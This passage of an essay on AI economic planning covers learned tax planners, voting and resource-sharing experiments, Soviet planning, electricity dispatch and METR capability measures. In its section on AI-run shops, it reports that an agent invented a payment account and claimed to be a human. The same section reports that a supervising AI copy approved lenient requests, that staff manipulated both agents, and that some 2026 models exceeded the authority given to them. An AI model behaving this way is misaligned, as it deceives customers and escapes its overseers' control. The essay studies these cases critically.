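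Training the planner and the workers at the same time is unstable, because each side's best choice keeps changing as the other learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by having the workers practise under random taxes before the planner started to learn alongside them.

They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For income at a given level, the formula sets the tax on the next dollar at

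tax rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *ae*).

Here *G* is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, *a* is how quickly the number of people falls as income rises, and *e* is how strongly people's income responds to tax. If *G* is 0.4, *a* is 1.5 and *e* is 0.25, the rate is 62%. If *e* doubles to 0.5, the rate falls to 44%.

In an economy that lasts only one step, Saez's formula gives the right answer, and the AI Economist learned almost exactly the same taxes. A later paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that in more complex economies, where the formula's assumptions fail, the learned taxes gave a better trade-off between equality and productivity than the alternatives, even though the simulated workers found ways to game the tax system. The one-step result is more reassuring because theory provides an independent check on it. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation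 for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), warns against using the policies from its simulation in the real world.

Later researchers replaced the workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 simulated workers skills and backgrounds based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chose how many hours to work, up to 100 a week, and another copy of the same language model set the taxes. All the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares.

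The planner adjusted the rates in the seven US tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points at a time and received the resulting change in the welfare score as feedback. Its taxes scored 93% higher than the actual US rates. Taxes found by a method based on Saez's work scored 114% higher, about a tenth better than the AI planner's. Saez's formula also scored higher in a simpler version with three brackets. These results don't support the improvement over Saez claimed in the paper's abstract. However, the Saez method started from the AI planner's taxes and improved on them, which suggests that the two work well together.

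The 93% gain is less impressive than it sounds. The score divided each worker's wellbeing by their pre-tax income, so someone earning $20,000 counted ten times as much as someone earning $200,000. Congress did not design US taxes to maximise that score. The score also included a penalty for workers who were unhappy with their taxes, and this unhappiness was a language model's estimate of how such workers would feel.

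When the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, it achieved 62% of the best possible score, because workers had no time to adjust before the next change. With 128 steps between changes, it achieved 90%. Real people can take years to retrain or move, so a planner that recalculated taxes every night could be learning from reactions that had barely begun.

Karten and colleagues used a small language model, with 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might set better taxes, but it would not necessarily simulate workers more realistically. Testing that would require comparing the simulated workers with real ones.

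### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared their simulated people with real ones. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people played an investment game in groups of four. In some groups, every player received 10 coins a round. In the others, one player received 10 and the other three each received the same smaller amount. Each player chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among the players.

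Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and invests 5, while three poor players each have 2 coins and invest both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Koster and colleagues compared the AI with three simple ways of dividing the fund.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins invested | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the percentage of their coins they invested | 2.5 | 5.0 |

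Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, players can do well by investing nothing, and investment fell over time. Paying in proportion to coins invested encourages investment but preserves the original inequality. The third rule pays in proportion to effort, which rewards the poor players for investing but can cost the rich player money. Rich players did not increase their investment under this rule.

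Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players, tested it on new people and repeated the process.

The resulting rule was closest to paying for effort, but players received almost nothing unless they invested about half their coins. In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the simple rules, then voted on which to use for some final rounds. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against payment by coins invested and 54.5% against payment for effort. Its advantage over payment for effort, the best of the rules philosophers had already thought of, was small, and it disappeared where inequality was greatest.

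The researchers trained a second AI on virtual players who tried to earn as much as possible, as people do in many economic models. In unequal groups, it mostly paid the three poor players, who had the most votes. The rich player soon stopped investing, which left everyone worse off, and 57% of people preferred the original AI's rule. The simulated workers in the AI Economist also care only about their own rewards, so its taxes might cause similar problems with real people.

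Human referees also did worse than the AI. According to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), researchers trained 61 experienced players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players then tried both kinds of referee, and 63% voted for the AI. The human referees were too reluctant to penalise the rich player and gave too little to poor players who invested most of what they had. They also had far less practice at the game than the AI.

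### Sharing a resource that can run out

The investment fund started afresh every round, so players could not exhaust it. A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), used a resource that players could exhaust. Groups of four started with a field of 200 flowers. Each round, a manager handed out flowers, and players chose how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. The number of returned flowers grew by 40%, but the field could never hold more than 200, and the game ended if it was empty.

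If the manager hands out all 200 flowers, players have to return about 143 to refill the field, since 143 × 1.4 = 200. They can keep the other 57, or about 14 each, every round indefinitely. If they return only half of what they receive, the field shrinks by 30% a round, and fewer than 6 flowers remain after ten rounds. Each player earns more in the short run by leaving the others to refill the field.

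In the first experiment, 160 groups each played 40 rounds without knowing how many there would be. The researchers compared an AI manager with three simple rules: equal shares, shares in proportion to what each player returned last time, and an even mixture of the two. They trained the AI on virtual players, as before, but this time to maximise the group's total earnings instead of its votes. The table includes the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same.

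| Manager | Games lasting 40 rounds | Games lasting 40 rounds with all four players | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and were permanently excluded. The field often survived because only one player was still using it. Groups with the AI manager earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equally distributed.

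But about a third of the AI's games still ended early, and it kept all four players in the game only slightly more often than the mixed rule did. The low inequality under the equal and mixed rules was not a success, since players mostly had equally little.

The AI usually stopped giving flowers to players who kept too many, but only for one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. It was strict when the field had few flowers and shared more equally when the field was full.

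Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a rule that they could explain to players. If the field contains *R* flowers, the manager divides a fraction

*w* = (*R* / 200)^22

equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. With a full field, everyone gets the same. At 190 flowers, the manager divides about a third equally, and at 180 only about a tenth.

In the second experiment, this simple rule produced about as much as the AI and shared it more equally. The researchers then trained a new AI on the additional data. The new AI produced more than the simple rule but again shared it less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked, but told the players with the AI manager only that it aimed to maximise everyone's earnings.

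This is one of the most encouraging results so far for a planner that gives advice. The AI found a strategy that people had not thought of, people worked out why it succeeded, and they could then use it without the AI. Koster and colleagues hope that AI can inform human policymakers in this way instead of replacing them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar attempts to learn better auctions and taxes.

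In another experiment, groups played three games in a row. Those with the new AI earned more than groups under the proportional rule in every comparison. Their earnings grew from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell.

### Beyond the rules of the game

In all these experiments, the designers decided what people could do. A player could keep flowers or return them, but not sell them secretly to another group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the AI Economist's advantage over other tax policies likewise depends on people not responding in ways that the simulation leaves out. None of these games would let a player act like Parson's factory manager, who ships weaker fertiliser when nobody can check.

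The AI systems also had scores that a computer could count immediately. Votes worked well as a score in the investment game because players had just tried both rules and knew what each had paid them. Citizens can't compare two climate policies this way because they would have to live under each one for a century before voting.

Ten flowers were worth only 8 pence, so a player who received none for five rounds lost very little. A planner could not cut off a family's food for five months to teach it to cooperate. If the planner had to guarantee everyone a minimum, it would lose some of the power that made the AI manager effective. The mixed rule came closest to such a guarantee by sharing half the field equally whatever players had done, and 70% of its games ended early. But it also handed out every flower each round. Koster and colleagues did not test a rule that guaranteed a small minimum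 and kept a reserve, which is probably what a planner trying to stay within the Doughnut should try first.

Koster and colleagues also deliberately kept players in the flower game from talking to each other or agreeing on their own rules, to see what a manager could achieve alone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can often manage shared resources themselves, and in laboratory games people cooperate more when they can talk or exclude those who don't contribute. The AI manager beat other managers, but it has not been tested against a group that governs itself. The game's one large field is also simpler than many connected ones. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) sets up a network in which each participant is also a local pool, to study whether a planner can sustain cooperation without controlling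 what individuals do.

In the games with people, players could not lobby the AI or change its objective. Karten and colleagues came closer to real politics by letting their simulated workers elect a new planner each tax year. With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on who won. The voters were language models, so the result is only suggestive, but the researchers had not programmed the majority to exploit the minority.

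An AI trained to win votes could learn to favour the majority at a minority's expense. In the investment game, the three poorer players had most of the votes, so favouring the majority usually reduced inequality. If the minority were poor, it would increase inequality. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their study of voting, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide whether to adopt the policies that an AI designs.

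## Observed cases: planning systems past and present

The AI manager in the flower game had at most 200 flowers to hand out, and its players could not lie to it. Governments, companies and grid operators have planned on a far larger scale, mostly without AI, using data from people whose bonuses and profits depended on the plan.

### Soviet planning

The Soviet Union ran most of its economy by plan from 1928 until the late 1980s. The Communist Party set the goal, which for most of that time was to build up heavy industry and military strength as fast as possible. The state planning committee, Gosplan, used "material balances" to turn this goal into targets. For each important product, planners drew up a table with the expected supply on one side and expected uses on the other.

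Suppose steel mills expect to make 100 units, and stocks and imports add 10. If machine builders, construction sites and railways ask for 120, the steel balance is 10 units short. Making more steel takes more coal and railway wagons, which upsets their balances too. Repeated rounds of adjustment, as in Cockshott's steel and coal calculation, would have brought supply and demand into line. But for decades Gosplan's staff did the sums by hand for hundreds of products, and they had time for only a few rounds. They often closed a gap by cutting supplies to the makers of consumer goods, or by telling factories to use less steel per machine, whether or not the factories knew how.

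Within a generation, Soviet planning built one of the world's largest heavy industries, a major achievement when judged by the Party's own goal. But the state's grain seizures to support this effort helped cause the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions of people.

Factories also met their targets in ways that defeated the targets' purpose. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted them in tonnes. Soviet whaling fleets, whose targets also depended on the size of the catch, killed roughly 180,000 whales that the government never reported to the International Whaling Commission. Crews discarded large parts of many carcasses. Whalers from market economies had already driven several species close to extinction, so overhunting was not unique to planned economies.

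Soviet managers had good reason to hide what their factories could produce, because planners usually started from this year's output when setting next year's target, a practice economists call the "ratchet". Joseph Berliner, who interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), described how they kept a margin of safety by understating capacity and asking for more materials than they needed.

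Suppose a plant can make 100 tonnes a year and has a target of 85. Its manager earns 100 roubles for meeting the target and 2 more for each percent above it, and next year's target will be this year's output plus 3%. If she makes all 100 tonnes, she earns about 135 roubles, but the next target is 103 and she misses it every year from then on. If she only meets the target each year, she earns 100 roubles a year for six years.

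A faster planner could make this problem worse. An AI system that recalculated the plan every night, as Samothrakis proposes, could raise the target the morning after a good day. The manager would be more willing to show what her plant can do if the planner promised to fix her target for several years, but a planner that always acts on the latest data would break that promise. Sensors on the machines might help more than faster calculation, because they would make spare capacity harder to hide.

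The worst environmental damage had a different cause, a plan that rewarded cotton production but set no minimum water level for the Aral Sea. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the two rivers that feed the sea, then the world's fourth-largest lake, to irrigate cotton. By 2007 it had lost about 90% of its area. Soviet water engineers had expected it to shrink, and some argued that the cotton would be worth more than the fish. With the same goals, better computers might only have helped planners drain the lake more efficiently. The outcome is close to what the theorem on omitted goals predicts.

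Better computing could therefore have fixed the mismatched totals and, given honest data, helped planners choose between production methods. It would not have saved the lake or stopped managers from making heavy chandeliers or hiding capacity.

### Why Kantorovich's methods stayed in the factory

Kantorovich's methods worked well where he could check the data himself. During the siege of Leningrad, he calculated how many trucks could cross the frozen Lake Ladoga, and how heavily loaded, given the wind, the temperature and the thickness of the ice. Pendergrass and Vettese write that he insisted on being out on the ice with the convoys. The goal was clear, the limits were physical, and he did not have to rely on reports from people who had a reason to exaggerate.

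He hoped to do the same for the whole economy without dictating every detail. He wanted a system of information, accounting and incentives that would let local managers judge their decisions from the point of view of the whole economy. This is much like charging shadow prices, and is closer to Parson's Price Max than to Quantity Max.

Soviet leaders let reformers optimise individual factories and even industries, but never the whole economy. Pendergrass and Vettese give two reasons. After Soviet forces crushed the Prague Spring of 1968, anything resembling market socialism became politically suspect. Optimising the whole economy would also have taken away officials' power to decide who got what, and without democracy, reformers had no way to build a coalition against them. Seymour (2022), in *Utopia in the age of climate crisis*, similarly notes that the people in charge had no incentive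 to hand over control, so the method was scarcely tried.

The Soviet record is therefore not a fair test of optimal planning. But it gives little reason for optimism, because the managers who hid capacity from Gosplan would also have supplied the production data for Kantorovich's equations.

### Cybersyn in Chile

Chile's socialist government took over many of the country's largest firms after 1970 and needed a way to manage them. In 1971 it invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help design Project Cybersyn. Each state factory would send a few figures a day, such as materials used, output and absenteeism, over a network of telex machines (typewriters that exchange messages over wires). A computer program in the capital, Santiago, compared each figure with its usual range to detect early signs of trouble. The factory would get the first warning, and higher officials would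 hear of the problem only if it persisted.

Cybersyn was designed to monitor factories, so it did not calculate a plan. Its best-known feature, a control room with swivel chairs and wall screens, was a prototype that never went into regular use. Its economic simulator stayed experimental. The system Beer's team built took its data from factories, not from every household as Seymour describes. A related idea to let households signal how satisfied they were got no further than trials.

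The telex network had its most serious test in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used it to find out which factories were short of materials, which roads were open and where the remaining trucks were. Participants later said that it helped keep essential goods moving with only about 200 trucks. According to Eden Medina's history of the project, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the network was the most useful part of the system during the crisis. People read the messages and decided what to do, so the episode is evidence for the value of fast communication in an emergency rather than for computer planning. The strike ended in November after President Salvador Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

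*Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), published by the free-market advocacy group FEE, treats Cybersyn as a failed attempt to coordinate the whole economy, citing the price controls, shortages and black markets of those years. But price controls can cause shortages whether or not a telex network links factories, and Cybersyn covered only part of state industry. Seymour suggests that modern data might have led to a different outcome, but supporters have no better evidence than critics because the military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could compare factories that used the full system with those that did not.

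### Planning inside large firms

Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that large-scale planning already works inside companies. Walmart's managers and software decide what goes where, so its warehouses do not bid against each other for trucks. Suppliers can see how fast their products are selling and make more before the shelves are empty. Amazon forecasts demand and moves goods to warehouses near customers before they order. Both companies handle enormous numbers of products, which weakens the claim that planning on this scale is too complicated to compute.

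Comparing Walmart's sales with national incomes overstates how much the company plans. Its sales were about $681 billion in the year to January 2025, more than the national income of many countries, but about three-quarters of that money paid for the goods it sold, most of which other firms had made. Walmart decides how many kettles to send to each shop, whereas a national planner would also have to decide how to make the kettles, the steel and the power stations. Amazon also plans less of its business than it seems to, because independent sellers account for more than half of the items sold on its site and set their own prices.

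The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 why firms plan. Using a market has costs, such as those of finding suppliers and negotiating contracts, so a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out through the market. Coase expected inventions like the telephone to make firms larger by making distant work easier to manage. AI may also lead firms to plan more transactions internally, but that would not show that a single plan for a whole country is best.

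Like the café chain, Walmart and Amazon can check their plans against outside prices, and would go bankrupt if they planned badly enough. A national planner would have neither safeguard. A firm can also judge its plans largely by profit, so it never has to decide how to weigh health against equality.

Phillips and Rozworski also use the American retailer Sears as a warning against internal markets. Its chief executive split it into competing divisions that bargained with each other, and it went bankrupt in 2018. Sears is one company and had many other problems, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence that internal markets fail.

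Walmart and Amazon show that software can track stock and move goods on a national scale, which an ecological planner would also need to do. But both companies plan around the costs they pay, so their success is not evidence that a planner can protect a river they can pollute for free.

### Electricity dispatch

Electricity grids resemble the proposal more closely. Supply has to match demand at every moment, or the grid becomes unstable and people may lose power. In much of the United States and in Australia, a central operator therefore runs an optimiser every five minutes to set how much each large power station generates. The largest American operator, PJM, serves about 65 million people this way.

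Each generator submits offers stating how much it can produce and at what price. The optimiser looks for the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any power line. The combination must also leave enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the sudden loss of a major line or power station.

Suppose a western town needs 200 megawatts and an eastern town needs 300. A coal plant in the west can produce up to 600 megawatts at €20 per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant in the east can produce up to 400 at €60. Without a limit on the line between the towns, the coal plant would supply both towns. If the line can carry only 200 megawatts, the coal plant can supply only 400, and the gas plant must supply the other 100.

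Each town's price is the cost of supplying it with one more megawatt-hour. In the west that is €20, because the coal plant has spare capacity. In the east it is €60, because the line is full. The €40 difference is the line's shadow price, meaning that one more megawatt of line capacity would save €40 an hour.

Now suppose that generating a megawatt-hour releases 1 tonne of carbon dioxide if the fuel is coal and 0.4 tonnes if it is gas, and that a government caps emissions at 320 tonnes an hour.

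| Limits | Coal output | Gas output | Price in west | Price in east | Cost per hour | Emissions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | €20 | €20 | €10,000 | 500 tonnes |
| Line | 400 | 100 | €20 | €60 | €14,000 | 440 tonnes |
| Line and carbon | 200 | 300 | €87 | €87 | €22,000 | 320 tonnes |

The carbon cap adds €8,000 an hour to the cost and cuts emissions by 120 tonnes, so its shadow price is about €67 a tonne. The line no longer needs to carry anything, and both towns pay the same price. In practice, governments usually enforce such caps through tradable permits. Generators include the permit price in their offers, so the optimiser favours cleaner plants.

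Electricity dispatch combines planning and markets. A central computer both sets quantities and calculates prices, which Parson treated as alternatives, but its cost data come from the generators' offers. A small generator usually does best by offering power at cost. If it asks for more, it may not run when running would have been profitable, and if it asks for less, it may have to run at a loss. This partly answers Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, because the operator can use what each plant's owner knows about its costs without visiting the plant.

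Large generators can still game the optimiser. A company with several plants can hold one back to raise the price the others receive, so regulators limit offers and watch for abuse. During California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, traders at the energy company Enron misled the grid operator much as Soviet managers had misled planners. They submitted schedules that made power lines look congested, then collected payments for relieving congestion that they had not really relieved.

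An optimiser also cannot provide power that does not exist. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze gas equipment and power plants. The grid operator had to cut off power to millions of homes, and more than 200 people died in the storm and its aftermath. High prices did not get the frozen equipment running again. With better dispatch, the operator could have distributed the cuts differently, but preventing most of them would have required winterising power plants and gas wells years earlier.

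Electricity is unusually easy to plan. It is a single product that can be measured precisely, engineers understand its physics well, and mistakes show up within seconds. Few people dispute that the grid should supply power reliably at low cost. The dispatch optimiser, which runs every five minutes, can also only use equipment that already exists. Most of the hardest choices, such as whether to build a wind farm or a new line, are left to investors, regulators and politicians. Planners do use linear programming to compare possible renewable energy systems, as Pendergrass and Vettese note.

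The nearest equivalent for nitrogen would be an operator for each river basin that takes bids from farmers, keeps nitrogen within the limit each river can absorb, and charges the resulting shadow price. Measurement would probably be the first obstacle, because nobody can meter the nitrogen leaving every field as precisely as the power leaving a generator.

### AI agents that ran shops

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether a general-purpose language model could run a business without the fixed mathematical procedure that dispatch software follows. With the AI safety firm Andon Labs, it put a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Andon Labs staff stocked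 the shop and posed as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to bear the request in mind. It offered metal cubes below cost, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although almost all its customers were Anthropic employees. After one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also claimed, for part of one night and the next morning, to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

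Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The business grew to machines in three cities, and loss-making weeks became rare. Claudius still had no access to a payment system for purchases, so a human had to approve them. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This suggests that rules and record-keeping helped at least as much as better judgement, although Anthropic changed so many things at once that nobody can separate their effects.

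Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The economist János Kornai described a similar problem in socialist economies, which he called the "soft budget constraint". Firms that expected the state to rescue them had little reason to avoid losses. Anthropic thinks the chief executive shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. If an AI national planner used a copy of itself as an auditor, the auditor might miss the planner's mistakes for the same reason.

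Employees were still better at exploiting the system than it was at detecting them. One persuaded both agents to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which has been illegal in the United States since 1958. Another convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggested name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that the colleague had been chosen as chief executive. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful caused many of these errors. Lobbyists trying to influence a planning system would be more determined than these employees and have much more to gain.

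The later tests gave AI agents more authority. A machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom ordered stock, set prices and was supposed to make a profit, but journalists quickly manipulated it, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop managed by AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company has also put AI agents in charge of cafés. A lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and customers. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. The agent thus has authority over people's work, though Andon Labs built in protections for the staff. The hiring shows that an agent can complete a long administrative task, but not that it can run a café profitably.

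These agents also had the same advantages as Walmart: they could look up market prices online, the experiment could end if they lost too much, and profit was a clear measure of success. Newer models would probably make fewer of Claudius's mistakes, but in 2026 some of them exceeded the authority people had given them, which is more dangerous than giving away merchandise.

### Albania's virtual minister

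In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but the government gave no details of human oversight. This would have delegated a striking amount of economic power to an AI system, since public tenders cover purchases from office supplies to motorways.

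The government actually delegated much less to Diella. By Rama's account, Diella had a minister's title but served as an adviser. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was making Diella responsible only for processing data and providing quick answers, not for governing or making final decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* also notes that procurement would not be left to Diella alone.

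Even the advisory role seems to have been slow to start. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported the economy minister as saying that the use of AI in procurement would begin that autumn, but *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives a target of autumn 2027. In November, Diella appeared in a video message to present a reform that centralises public purchasing, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports. That is a spokesperson's job, and there is no public record of tenders that would show whether Diella reduces corruption.

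Meanwhile, prosecutors placed the director of the state agency that created Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest. El País reports that the investigation covers allegations of rigged tenders and the intimidation of a businessman to make him withdraw from one. Katerina Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations are unproven and concern people rather than the software's decisions. They still expose a weakness in Rama's argument that technology has no friends or relatives to favour, because the people who build it, supply its data and write the conditions of each tender do have them.

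### How far current systems are from the planner

The most widely used measure of what AI agents can do by themselves is the "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours is likely to succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can keep working, so it does not imply that the model would fail after running a shop for two hours.

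The time horizons of the best models have grown quickly and become hard to measure with METR's tests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that just 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people at least 16 hours. METR itself warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, so the 16-hour figure does not mean that AI progress stopped there.

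AI time horizons had been doubling about every four months. If that continued from 16 hours, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after seven doublings, or a little over two years. But each doubling may not represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend to a year also assumes that tasks keep getting harder in the same way up to that length.

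AI progress could also speed up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a METR investigation that found Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version, and the finding covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

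National planning is harder to measure than programming. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole. It also compares agents with people new to the project, rather than experienced employees who know the organisation.

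OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the gap between benchmark results and real work can be. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's cleaner tasks, an earlier model from another company had already reached a 50% success rate at task lengths of 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do. He is right that results on the two kinds of task are very different. But in March OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% and 13% of the real tasks in those two ranges, so they were also improving quickly at real work.

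A 50% success rate is also far too low for a planner whose decisions depend on each other. Even if each decision has a 90% chance of being right, a plan that needs 20 linked decisions to be right has only a 12% chance of working as intended. Checks and the ability to correct errors would improve the odds, as they did in Anthropic's shop.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report rapid progress but say that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

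An AI planner would need both technical skill and judgement. Current models are close to their best when writing the optimisation program, cleaning the data and checking that the totals match, and closer to their worst when deciding which harms the data leave out or whether a set of weights reflects what people care about. Training may improve this judgement more slowly, because reinforcement learning works best when success is quick to check. A computer can test in minutes whether a program runs, but it would take decades to find out whether a plan for a river basin had kept people fed and the fish alive.

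## Authority and consent: who sets the goal and who can overrule the planner

Even a planner with excellent judgement would have no right to run an economy unless people gave it that right. They would have to decide who sets its goal, how much it may do without approval, and who can overrule it.

### Why a government might tie its own hands

Elections make long-term limits hard to keep. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has 1,000 million tonnes left in its share of the global carbon budget. If it starts cutting emissions steadily now, it has about 20 years to reach zero. If the government waits until after an election four years away, the country will have used 400 million tonnes and have only 12 years left to make the same cut. Emissions would then have to fall by more than 8 million tonnes a year instead of 5 million, which gives the next government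 a stronger reason to wait too.

A planner that set the carbon limit wouldn't have to win an election. Many countries similarly let an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut them before a vote. But a central bank has a fairly narrow job, and the public finds out within a few years whether inflation is near its target. A carbon planner would affect much more of people's lives, and they might wait decades to learn whether it had set the right limit.

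This is an argument for a firm carbon limit, with or without AI. A law could let parliament tighten the limit with one vote but require two votes, with an election in between, to loosen it. Voters could still get the limit loosened, which matters because it may be wrong.

Speed is a better reason to use AI in particular. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that if machines come to far surpass human intelligence, governments may need to act unusually quickly and decisively because events could move too fast for ordinary institutions. They do not propose handing over the economy, and they want decision-makers to understand the technology well enough not to depend on conflicting expert pronouncements. A planner could recalculate farm support within hours of a failed harvest, but ministers' approval would mean little if they had only minutes to check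 the result.

Delegation could also make governments more open about trade-offs. Parson points out that an AI planner needs people to spell out values that politicians can otherwise leave vague. Voters could then see how much income a government was prepared to give up for cleaner rivers. But vagueness can also help people agree. A farmer and a conservationist may both support a subsidy for hedgerows, the farmer for the shelter and the conservationist for the birds. If they first had to agree on how many euros a skylark is worth, they might never reach a deal. Benanav's boards would avoid this problem by keeping such criteria separate.

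### Who controls the goal

Parson wants some democratic process to choose the main numbers in Max's objective. A legislature could put them into law and revise them periodically, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set them. He also considers an expert agency working under aims that the legislature has set. A jury would be harder to lobby in advance, because nobody knows who will serve on it. An agency would understand the model better but would probably spend more time with the industries it affects.

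None of these bodies would control everything that matters. Turning a number in a statute into a charge on a sack of fertiliser requires many technical choices, and Parson expects many people to want to influence them quietly. An airline lobbyist could leave the public numbers unchanged and persuade the modellers that the warming effect of aircraft vapour trails is too uncertain to include. Parson adds that people may not notice such influence, because the planner looks like a neutral machine.

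An advisory planner has the same weakness, since a biased model produces biased options. But voters can reject the options, and rival experts have time to find the bias before anyone acts on it. A planner that sets prices or quantities puts the bias into effect immediately.

### From a price on carbon to a price on people

Max could charge everyone the same amount for a tonne of carbon, or it could set a separate adjustment for each buyer and seller. Parson sees benefits in the second approach. Max could charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more, so that every purchase slightly reduced inequality. It could also collect tax without discouraging trade. If a buyer would pay up to €70 for something the seller would part with for €50, Max could take €5 of the €20 gain and both would still want the deal, whereas an ordinary tax of €25 would stop it.

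To do this, Max would need a lot of information about each person and would be able to punish them. Parson begins with a sympathetic case, in which Max might charge firms for the harm done by managers who make their workers miserable. But people also harm each other outside work, and once Max can price bad behaviour, a majority might ask it to charge people for being grumpy, having a secret vice or belonging to an unpopular religion. Parson warns that Max could end up controlling people completely by pricing their labour and everything they buy, without forbidding anything.

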